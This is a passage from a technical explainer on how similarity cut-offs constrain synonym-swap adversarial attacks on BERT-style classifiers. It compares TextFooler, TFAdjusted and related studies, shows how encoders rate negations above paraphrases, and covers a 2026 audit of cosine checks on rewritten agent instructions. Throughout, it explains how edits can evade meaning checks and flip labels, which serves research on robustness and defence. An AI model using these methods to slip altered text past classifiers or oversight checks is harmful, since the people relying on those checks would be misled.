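The rule for short texts may explain why, in the TextFooler paper, removing the sentence check made little difference on SNLI, a set of inference problems. BERT's accuracy under attack went from 4.0% to 3.6%, and average similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. On short film reviews, removing the check lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, so it had been blocking many edits that would have changed the predicted label. Jin and colleagues suggest that USE is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. But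 SNLI sentences average eight words, so if the original program also skipped short texts, the check was already off for most of them.

### The original or the previous version

The TextFooler paper doesn't make clear which text each candidate is compared with. TextAttack's code compares each candidate with the latest edited version, so small accepted changes can accumulate.

The edit from "late" to "delayed" scored 0.96, so it turned the embedding by an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta = 0.96$. If each further edit turns the embedding by the same angle in the same direction, the angles add up, and the cosine with the original after $k$ edits is $\cos(k\theta)$. With 512 dimensions, the turns may instead be unrelated. If each turn is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine is $(\cos\theta)^k$.

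| Edits | Cosine with previous version | Cosine with original, same direction | Cosine with original, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.422 | 0.849 |
| 6 | 0.960 | −0.132 | 0.783 |

At a cut-off of 0.878, comparing each version with the original would reject the second edit in one case and the fourth in the other, while comparing it with the previous version would accept every edit in the table. Real edits can partly cancel each other out, so the drift may be smaller in practice.

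A news item in Chiang and Lee's paper shows how far an attack can move a text from the original. A team that "has officially announced the first launch date for its manned rocket" became one that "had solemnly proclaim the first began timeline for its desolate bomb". TextAttack's version of TextFooler made these edits, so each swap had passed its own check. Small changes adding up across swaps may not be the only cause, because "bomb" is a poor replacement for "rocket" even as a single edit.

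The TextFooler paper doesn't specify the scale of its similarity scores, so they can't be used to determine how much drift occurs. Finished film reviews averaged 0.65 in the attack on BERT. That is far below a cosine limit of 0.878 if the score is a cosine, but if it is $1 - \theta$, as in the released code, it corresponds to an angle of 0.35 radians and a cosine of 0.94, well within the limit.

### What "TextFooler's settings" refers to

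Published descriptions of the attack differ on nearly every setting.

| Setting | Jin and colleagues' paper | TextAttack's code | Chiang and Lee's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Cosine | Angular | Cosine |
| Sentence cut-off | No value given | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Text encoded | Whole sentence | 15-word window | Seven words on each side |
| Compared with | Original in the prose, latest version in the pseudocode | Latest version | Original |
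| Cut-off for single words | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two sentence cut-offs are the same limit on different scales, and the two windows are the same length. The disagreement over the reference text is real, and it affects the edited texts Chiang and Lee analyse, because those came from TextAttack.

The cut-offs for other attacks in their list vary widely. CLARE requires a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of almost 0.8 radians. A stricter version of TextFooler, with limits based on human ratings, requires 0.98, or 0.2 radians. The list gives a cosine of 0.936 for BAE, but this is also the *angular* similarity for 0.2 radians, so an angular figure may have been mistaken for a cosine. If so, the limit is looser than intended, because a cosine of 0.936 allows an angle of 0.36 radians.

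### The companion check on single words

TextFooler also compares each replacement with the original word, using a fixed table of word vectors. Ordinary word vectors are a poor guide to synonyms because they place words that appear in similar contexts close together, including antonyms. For example, people write about late trains and punctual trains in much the same way, so "late" and "punctual" have similar vectors.

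TextFooler's table therefore holds counter-fitted vectors. *Counter-fitting*, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts word vectors after training. It pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart, while disturbing the rest of the arrangement as little as possible. The TextFooler paper gives the cosine cut-off for replacements as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers concluded from the released code and their own tests that it was 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between the two vectors, while 0.5 allows up to 60. Because the attack never changes the same word twice, it always compares a replacement with the original word, so the word check can't drift as the sentence check can.

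Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine between counter-fitted vectors separates correct synonyms from other words. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, which counter-fitting was designed to separate from synonyms, but only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense. Each spelling has only one vector, so "late" has the same vector whether it means delayed or dead, and a similarity cut-off may allow "deceased" to replace it in either case.

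Some antonyms also get through. A GitHub user found a review in TextFooler's published output where "unthinkable" had been replaced with "imaginable". The lists used for counter-fitting may not have included that pair. Chiang and Lee could also have missed such cases, since they counted only the antonyms in WordNet, a lexical database.

Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 closest counter-fitted neighbours of each word that TextFooler had changed in news items. On average, only 1.2 were WordNet synonyms in any sense, and about 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, but the cut-offs clearly have to remove most of these neighbours.

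### BERTScore: matching token by token

BERTScore, a measure from 2019, keeps a separate vector for each token instead of merging them into one. The vectors come from a model such as BERT and depend on context. The program pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the cosines. For an original $x$ with tokens $x_i$ and an edited text $x'$ with tokens $x'_j$,

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i, x'_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i, x'_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

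Recall, $R$, measures how much of the original has a counterpart in the edited text, and precision, $P$, measures how much of the edited text has a counterpart in the original. Suppose an attack changes "train was late" to "train was very late", and the three original words have best-match cosines of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Recall is their average, 0.97. If the best cosine for "very" is only 0.45, precision, the average over all four words, is 0.84, and $F_1$ is 0.90. Deleting a word would lower recall instead.

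TextAttack lets users set a minimum BERTScore as a constraint. By default it uses $F_1$ and compares each candidate with the original text, which prevents drift. The constraint has no window setting, so one swap lowers the score less in a longer text. If a new word's best match is 0.4 and every other token matches perfectly, the score is 0.97 for a text of 20 tokens and 0.997 for one of 200. A fixed cut-off of 0.98 would block that swap in the short text and accept it in the long one.

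## Choosing the similarity cut-off

A similarity check makes a *false acceptance* when it lets through an edit that changes the meaning, and a *false rejection* when it blocks an edit that keeps it. Raising the cut-off reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections. A cut-off could avoid both errors only if the encoder scored every edit that keeps the meaning above every edit that changes it.

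Suppose the rail company's testers collect 200 edited complaints, and readers decide that 80 keep the original meaning and 120 do not. The table shows invented results for three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Good edits accepted (of 80) | Bad edits accepted (of 120) | False rejections | False acceptances | Bad share of label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76 | 72 | 5% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 24 | 25% | 20% | 67% |
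| 0.98 | 20 | 3 | 75% | 2.5% | 43% |

The last column assumes that half of the bad edits flip the classifier's label, compared with a tenth of the good ones. Bad edits are likely to flip it more often because many of them also change the correct label. At a cut-off of 0.90, the check stops four out of five bad edits, yet two thirds of the attack's successes are bad edits. The false acceptance rate over all edits is therefore a poor estimate of how many of the texts that an attack returns are bad.

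Attacks also succeed most often when they use the least similar words the limits allow. In *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), Berger, Riezler and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with simple programs that replaced words with one of their 50 nearest neighbours, with no other constraints. A program that always chose the most distant of the 50 flipped the label of 78.3% of texts, compared with 55.5% for one that always chose the closest.

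How strict the cut-off should be depends on the purpose of the attack. A company looking for mistakes to fix can accept a loose cut-off, since its staff can discard bad edits by hand. In a paper that reports only a success rate, false acceptances inflate the result. False rejections are the bigger danger for anyone who wants to claim that a classifier is robust, because they hide real errors.

### Setting the limits from human ratings

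Neither TextFooler (3.28) nor GeneticAttack (2.70) reached the average meaning rating of 4 that Morris and colleagues required. GeneticAttack had the stricter cut-off for single words, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75 compared with TextFooler's 0.5. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because it also compares whole sentences. However, the two attacks targeted different classifiers, BERT for TextFooler and an older kind of neural network for GeneticAttack, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the sentence check.

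They then used ratings to choose new limits, in two steps.

1. Crowd workers saw pairs of words and rated whether swapping one for the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. The researchers grouped the pairs by the cosine between their counter-fitted vectors, in bins of 0.02, and settled on a minimum of 0.9.
2. With the word limit fixed at 0.9, the researchers ran the attack at sentence cut-offs of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per setting. At 0.98, they agreed on average that the meaning had survived.

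This method ties the cut-offs to a stated standard, unlike copying a number from an earlier paper. But the standard is an average. If half the texts scored 5 and the other half scored 3, meaning workers were unsure about them, the set would still pass. The word survey also left out context, so it could not detect synonyms that had the wrong sense.

A more serious gap is that the sentence survey covered only texts that had passed the check, so it could detect false acceptances but not how many good edits the check had blocked. The 0.98 sentence cut-off also depends on the 0.9 word cut-off, because every text in the survey had already met the word limit.

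### Success before and after

The tightened attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search but adds the two new limits and a grammar checker that blocks any new error. Morris and colleagues compared it with TextFooler on BERT classifiers for three review datasets and two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success (%), TextFooler | Success (%), TFAdjusted |
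|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The Yelp texts still fell slightly short of the required 4. Judges were also less able to tell which short film reviews a computer had altered. They were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% for TextFooler.

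The "before" figure for TextFooler on short film reviews is uncertain. Morris and colleagues report a success rate of 86.6% in this comparison but 91.1% in their test of search methods. The lower figure exactly matches the rate implied by the accuracies in the original TextFooler paper, so it may come from the original program and the higher one from the TextAttack version. Measured from 91.1%, the fall is 80.5 points instead of 76.0.

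To find out which limit mattered most, the researchers removed one at a time and ran the attack again.

| Limit removed | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| Grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

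*(Attack success rate, %)*

The 0.9 cut-off on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even with the 0.98 sentence cut-off still in place. Researchers who use only the sentence cut-off should therefore not expect TFAdjusted's quality.

The search method affected success rates much less than the constraints did. Replacing TextFooler's constraints with TFAdjusted's lowered success by more than 80 percentage points under either search, while switching between the searches changed it by less than 4. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's on 10.6%, and the resulting texts had similar meaning ratings (4.11 and 4.06). GeneticAttack's search needed 4,432 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

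### Robust classifier or narrow search?

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when edits must preserve meaning and grammar. But attack success would also fall if the constraints blocked valid edits, or if the search tried too few kinds of edit to find them.

Berger and colleagues counted the replacements allowed by a word-similarity cut-off of 0.9. In a table of 65,713 counter-fitted vectors, the average word has 0.72. Among words with at least one replacement, the average is 2.63, which implies that about 73% of the words in the table have none. A program restricted to these replacements can therefore search only a small fraction of the ways to reword a review.

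In their own experiments, Berger and colleagues required a word cosine of 0.9, a BERTScore of 0.9 and an unchanged part of speech. Under these constraints, the established search methods succeeded on 17% to 22% of short film reviews, compared with nearly 100% without constraints. Repeatedly picking permitted words at random succeeded on 17.3%. Berger and colleagues see this as a sign that the classifiers are fragile, because about three near-synonyms per word are often enough to flip the label. That is a fair argument against calling BERT robust, but it depends on the flips being valid, and the researchers did not ask people to judge them.

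The limits both helped and hurt in ten film reviews that Morris and colleagues picked at random. TextFooler changed BERT's prediction on nine of the ten, and TFAdjusted on only one. TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the criticism, so blocking that edit was right. It had also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT went from 99.1% confident that the review was negative to 86.6% confident that it was positive. Many readers would accept that swap, in which case TFAdjusted missed a real mistake by BERT. The one edit that met the new limits changed "clever bits" to "clever traits", which is arguably a worse replacement than "presentable".

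### Judging the attacks swap by swap

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, make the strongest claim for robustness. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers of news topics (AG News) and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers looked at 100 word swaps, each shown in an 11-word stretch of text, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the meaning had survived. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack on a text counted as valid only if every swap in it was valid.

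The workers had not rated complete texts, so the researchers estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid swaps. For TextFooler, $q$ was about 0.24. An attack that changes one word then has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has 5.8%, and one that changes three has 1.4%.

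| Attack | Limits on similarity | Mean rating of swaps (1–7) | Swaps above 5 | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | USE 0.878, words 0.5 | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | None, but takes synonyms from WordNet | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | USE 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | USE 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

BAE had the strictest cut-off for sentence similarity but the worst ratings. It sets no cut-off for word similarity and takes its replacements from a language model that predicts words from context, so a high sentence cut-off can't make up for a poor source of words.

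The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid assumes that whether one swap is valid doesn't depend on the others. Hauser and colleagues argue that this overstates the share of valid attacks, since people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even when each is acceptable alone. But valid swaps may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate understate that share. If $q$ were 0.48 in half the texts and 0 in the other half, the average would still be 0.24, but 5.5% of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%.

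An edit is "invalid" here if it changes the text's meaning, even if the gold label still applies. Readers in the 2023 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues usually gave reviews edited by TextFooler the same label as the dataset, so an edit that fails Hauser and colleagues' test can still expose a real classification error.

### The same cut-off with a different reference text

To stop the drift that TextFooler's sentence check allows, Hauser and colleagues compared each candidate with the original text instead of the latest version. They then tried several combinations of limits.

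| Word cut-off | Sentence cut-off (USE cosine) | Compared with | Success on AG News (%) | Success on Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Latest version | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5 | 11.1 |

TextFooler applied the sentence check in a way that blocked very little. Changing only the reference text, and neither cut-off, lowered its success rate by 60 percentage points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Most of its success on AG News therefore depended on drift.

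Hauser and colleagues regard even their tightest settings as moderate. They criticise Morris and colleagues' limits of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences because these exclude swaps that Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted at lower scores. The objection is sound for single words, because both studies used counter-fitted vectors. It is weaker for sentences, because Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 for a BERT encoder trained further on sentence similarity, whereas Hauser and colleagues used USE.

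TextFooler also tends to fool BERT by replacing common words with rare ones. On AG News, the median word it removed had appeared 736 times in the classifier's training data, and the median replacement only 18 times. On Yelp the figures were 4,240 and 19. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of its texts with randomly substituted neighbours, TextFooler's success rate dropped from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Unfamiliar vocabulary thus seems to explain a good part of BERT's weakness, which still matters because ordinary writers use rare words too.

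Hauser and colleagues brought the rates below 5% by also classifying eight randomly altered copies of each text and adding up the outputs. This figure is poor evidence of robustness, because the adversarial texts had been chosen to fool the classifier without that step. An attacker facing the whole system would search for texts that fool all of it, and they acknowledge that they did not test this.

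### Limits that keep the attack strong

Some researchers choose limits for a different reason. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, wanted to compare defences under equal conditions, so they gave every attack the same four limits:

- a USE similarity of at least 0.84, following TextFooler;
- at most 50 candidate replacements per word;
- changes to at most 30% of the words in AG News texts and 10% in IMDB reviews;
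- at most 50 queries for each word in the text.

The paper chose its limits on candidates and changed words by measuring how far BERT's accuracy fell under attack. Beyond 50 candidates, for example, accuracy barely fell any further. This method finds the point where loosening a limit stops helping the attack, which may be far from the point where readers would say the meaning has changed.

Under these limits, TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of AG News texts and 88.8% of IMDB reviews. BERT-Attack reached 71.0% and 93.7%, and TextBugger, which can also misspell words, reached 75.0% and 94.3%. Limiting changes to a tenth of the words evidently did not protect BERT on IMDB, but a tenth of an average 208-word review is still about 20 words. Li and colleagues also did not require a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement or report human ratings, so the high success rates could reflect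 a fragile classifier, many bad edits, or both.

Together, the studies from 2020 and 2021 give good reason to reject 85% or 95% as the rate at which valid synonym swaps fool BERT, but they don't establish the true rate. Any valid flips that a strict attack finds are a minimum, since a better search or a full paraphrase might find more. To learn how many valid flips the limits exclude, researchers would have to let the program continue past each rejected candidate, collect the rejected edits that flip the label, and ask people to rate them.

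### When two success rates are comparable

A researcher can attribute a difference in success to the classifier, the search method or the constraints only by holding the other two fixed. Published attacks rarely allow this. For example, TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists limits on the share of changed words, word distance and fluency for GeneticAttack, but only a USE similarity limit for BAE.

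Seemingly minor test conditions can also matter. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. TextFooler succeeded on 66.1% of AG News texts when SAFER averaged the copies' scores, but on 17.6% when it counted their votes. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so swapping a single word rarely changed the score that guides TextFooler's search. With averaged scores, TextFooler's success rate also fell to 50.3% if SAFER trained on the attacker's own list of synonyms, which a real defender wouldn't have.

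In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tested several misspelling attacks on a simple phishing classifier. DeepWordBug, which could make up to 30 single-character edits per email, succeeded on 96.6% of emails. A modified TextBugger, which had to keep a USE cosine similarity of at least 0.8, succeeded on 73.1%. Pruthi, which could change only one character per word in a limited number of words, succeeded on 8.0%. The ranking may reflect these limits more than the quality of the attacks.

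### Values in use

The cut-offs in these studies can't be put in order of strictness by size alone.

| Study or attack | Sentence measure | Sentence cut-off | Word cut-off | Basis for the sentence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, as coded in TextAttack | USE, angular | 0.841 (cosine 0.878) | 0.5 | Original program |
| TFAdjusted, by Morris and colleagues | BERT trained on similarity, cosine | 0.98 | 0.9 | Human ratings |
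| Berger and colleagues | BERTScore | 0.9 | 0.9 | Existing benchmark |
| Hauser and colleagues | USE, cosine | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Range of settings for comparison |
| Li and colleagues | USE, described as cosine | 0.84 | None | TextFooler |
| Kulal and colleagues | USE, cosine | 0.8 | None | Usual value for the attack |

A BERTScore of 0.9 and a USE cosine of 0.9, for example, can let through quite different edits. Even on single words, authors may state the same limit in different units. For vectors of length 1,

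$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same limit as a maximum distance of 0.447. Here a formula converts one scale into the other exactly. No formula converts a USE score into a score from another encoder, because two edits with the same USE score can get different scores from the other model.

A researcher can move a standard between encoders by scoring the same human-rated pairs with both. Morris and colleagues published their survey results, so a researcher could run their pairs through a newer encoder and look for the score at which the average rating reaches 4. But those pairs came from synonym-swap attacks on BERT, so they can't be used to justify a cut-off for misspellings such as the "acount" and "rep1y" in Kulal and colleagues' phishing emails. A different classifier will also fail on different edits. After choosing a provisional cut-off, the researcher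 would still need to run the attack on the new classifier and have people rate the label flips it finds, along with a sample of the flips that the cut-off blocked.

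## What similarity scores wrongly accept and wrongly reject

Sentence encoders respond strongly to shared words, so they often score a negation above a true paraphrase. When that happens, any cut-off strict enough to block the negation also blocks the paraphrase.

### Pairs that get the wrong score

In the table below, the film pair comes from *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, the drug instruction from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), and the polar bear example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025).

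| Original | Compared with | Same meaning? | Encoder | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This movie is so good" | "This movie is so bad" | No | USE | 0.90 |
| "Withhold the study drug…" | "Administer the study drug…" | No | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.96 |
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | The same headline, negated | No | Nine recent encoders | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | Nearly | The same nine | 0.82 to 0.95 |

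Negation reverses a sentence's meaning but keeps most of its words. Eight of the nine encoders Cao tested scored a negated headline as more similar to the original than a paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. These were general-purpose models such as BGE, E5 and GTE, all newer than the encoders in most attack programs. Cao also tested eight such models on sentence pairs that people had rated as close to identical in meaning. On average, the models scored the negation above the close match in about 23% of cases.

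Antonyms cause similar errors, because encoders that learn from context tend to place opposites close together, as ordinary word vectors do.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of error with one method. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one element, and generates a new sentence from the result. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". The researchers then checked whether 29 embedding models scored the altered sentence at least as high as a true paraphrase of the original.

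| Change to the sentence | Altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Swapped roles | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| More general word | 8.7% |

The low figures for removed details and more general words need careful interpretation. The researchers kept only altered sentences that an entailment model (a program that judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another) marked as contradictions with over 90% confidence. Dropping a detail seldom produces a contradiction, so the test leaves out most ordinary losses of information.

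Similarity scores may handle changed numbers even worse. Frias tested an encoder on altered instructions and on faithful rewrites. When a quantity or unit had been changed, the encoder scored the faithful rewrite higher in only 16% of comparisons in one set of texts and 7% in another. When "must" had been weakened to "should", the figures were 0% and 12.5%. The sets were small, with 56 altered instructions across all types, but the pattern suggests that a similarity score could miss a change from "07:24" to "07:42", which the rail company's check has to catch. A rule that forbids changes to digits would be more reliable.

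Encoders also score true paraphrases too low when the wording differs. Li and colleagues used paraphrase pairs from PAWS, which have an average word-overlap score of 0.9, and pairs written by ChatGPT, which average 0.4. LaBSE, one of the 29 models, scored 0.97 out of 1 on the PAWS test and 0.54 on the ChatGPT test. The best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The average similarity of 0.454 for the *Hatebench* paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that an attack has changed the meaning.

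### What averaging does to a long text

A toy model shows how much of this can come from averaging word vectors. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1, different words have vectors at right angles, and a text's vector is the mean of its word vectors. Take a text of $n$ different words and replace $k$ of them with unrelated words.

Each of the $n-k$ words that remain adds $1/n^2$ to the dot product of the two text vectors, and the other words add nothing. Each text vector has length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine is therefore

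$$\cos\theta = \frac{(n-k)/n^2}{(1/\sqrt{n})(1/\sqrt{n})} = \frac{n-k}{n} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

| Words in text | Cosine after one replacement | Replacements allowed at 0.878 | Replacements allowed at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 6 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 24 | 4 |

A cut-off of 0.98 blocks any replacement in a 10-word text but allows one in a 50-word text. The cut-off applies equally to every word, so the one allowed replacement may change the only word that decides the gold label.

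The model also reproduces other failures. Adding a new word such as "not" to an $n$-word text gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which is 0.953 for 10 words and passes a 0.98 cut-off once the text has 25 words. Swapping the snake and the tiger gives a cosine of exactly 1, because a mean ignores word order. "Nobody liked the ending" scores 0.75 against its opposite, "Everybody liked the ending", but only 0.22 against a paraphrase, "The conclusion pleased no one", because they share only the word "the".

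Real encoders differ from this model in ways that partly offset each other. Their word vectors are not at right angles. If each replacement has a cosine of $s$ with the word it replaces and is unrelated to the rest of the text, the score becomes

$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{k(1-s)}{n}.$$

An antonym with $s = 0.8$ would then score 0.98 even in a 10-word text. However, most encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, so they can register word order, and "not" can affect the vectors around it. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier geometric work to argue that this sensitivity is limited, because an encoder that keeps a text close to the topics it mentions is pushed towards representing the text as something like a sum of its parts, which is the same in any order.

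Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items with random common words, and the USE scores were higher than the toy model predicts. The items averaged about 39 words, so the toy model predicts a cosine of about 0.74 after ten replacements. USE's average stayed above roughly 0.80, even though the researchers used 15-word windows, which give lower scores than whole texts.

In a 15-word window, one unrelated word lowers the toy score to 0.933 whether the full text has 20 words or 2,000. Regardless of text length, a cut-off of 0.98 would block that word and TextFooler's 0.878 would allow it. But a window doesn't help an encoder tell a synonym from an antonym. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, preferred to encode whole texts because the two similarity models being tested were trained on complete inputs.

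### A 2026 audit of fixed cut-offs

Frias's audit, from August 2026, concerns software for AI agents. Many of these programs use a cosine cut-off to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, for example to drop duplicate documents, reuse stored answers, or check that a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. An attack's meaning check makes the same kind of decision, but the task is harder because the attack program searches for edits that pass.

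The audit paired each of 20 short sentences with four variants. Two variants kept the meaning and two reversed it. In each case, one stayed close to the original wording and the other used mostly different words. Frias ran the resulting 80 pairs through nine encoder set-ups based on seven models.

This design separates changes in meaning from changes in wording, which are usually linked because people tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and to restate it by rewriting the whole sentence. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. Close-worded reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. In all 180 cases, the close-worded reversal moved the embedding less than the full restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

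The embeddings did reflect the reversal in meaning, but a difference in wording hid the effect. Frias at first took the encoders' apparent failure to detect reversals for a main finding. However, the restatements had changed far more words than the reversals, which made word overlap a *confounder*, a second difference between the groups that could produce the result by itself. When overlap was similar, reversal moved the embedding *more* than restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons.

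A word-swapping attack produces candidates that share most of their words with the original, so checking them is close to the matched comparison. In that comparison, one BGE model ranked a same-meaning text above a reversal 90% of the time on one task and 79% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. Over all the matched pairs, the encoder in the deployed system that Frias audited did so only 53.5% and 44% of the time. A better encoder may therefore help considerably against synonym swaps. When an attack paraphrases freely, differences in wording can still affect the score more than differences in meaning.

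Fixed cut-offs did badly even with the strong encoders. The best cut-off for similarly worded pairs differed from the best for reworded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, with a median of 0.26. Frias tried five cut-offs, from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from real software or a vendor's advice. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-meaning and changed-meaning pairs, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 with a median of 0.525. Guessing would score 0.5.

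A program can measure word overlap, so it could in principle adjust similarity scores for it. Frias predicted that a rule using both cosine similarity and overlap would work, then fitted one. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set of instructions and 0.533 on a separately written set, where the relation between wording and meaning was different.

The deployed system's check for rewritten instructions caught none of the 56 altered texts, because they all scored above its cut-off, a cosine similarity of 0.60. Raising the cut-off would hardly have helped, because the altered texts' scores (0.832 to 0.9997) overlapped with those of the faithful rewrites (0.869 to 0.993). Even a cut-off chosen using the correct labels reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.573 on one set and 0.550 on the other.

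The audit is small. One person labelled the pairs, one language model generated the texts, and AI agents rather than independent people critically reviewed its claims. Its percentages may not hold for film reviews or passengers' complaints. The argument about the confounder is more general and casts doubt on any study that compares one-word reversals with full rewrites and attributes the whole difference to the encoder.

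### Wrong senses and wrong word forms

Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words that attacks use. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which groups them by sense, but it draws on every sense of a word, including those that don't fit the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits the sense of "recommend", while "urge" belongs to a different one. In successful attacks on a news classifier, PWWS replaced 26,600 words, about 20% of them with a synonym in the right sense and 75% with a synonym in the wrong sense. It replaced most of the rest with another form of the same word.

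The true share of bad swaps is uncertain because a program assigned the word senses, and such programs make mistakes. PWWS applies no similarity check, so the 75% shows how many doubtful words a check may have to catch, not how many it lets through.

To test whether USE could detect invalid swaps, Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items at the positions TextFooler had changed. They used one kind of replacement at a time, including right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, random words and other forms of the same word. For a given number of swaps, the two kinds of synonym had almost equal average scores, and antonyms scored only slightly lower. The scores for valid and invalid swaps overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

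Changes of word form got the highest similarity scores. The cosine between counter-fitted word vectors also tended to be higher for "recommend" and "recommends" than for "recommend" and a true synonym. Raising the cut-off on either score therefore removes synonyms before it removes wrong verb forms.

Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, missed most of those forms. They took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to forms that were certain to be wrong. LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. Many successful edits by TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, are ungrammatical because its high similarity limits favour changed word forms and its grammar checker often misses them.

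### Attacks on the similarity check

Morris asked what would happen if an attack targeted the meaning check instead of the classifier. In one example, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". An edit turned the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but USE gave the edit a similarity of 0.93. A standard attack would have counted this as a success against the classifier.

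Morris calls such a text a *second-order adversarial example*, because the similarity model made the mistake. A *first-order* example keeps the meaning and fools the classifier. Second-order examples are false acceptances, and a search can find them even when the check makes few errors. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 2% of bad edits, and a program tries 50 bad edits that would each flip the label. If the errors are independent, the chance at least one gets through is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%.

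To compare similarity models, Morris ran two attacks at each cut-off:

1. A first-order attack replaced words with WordNet synonyms until the classifier's label flipped.
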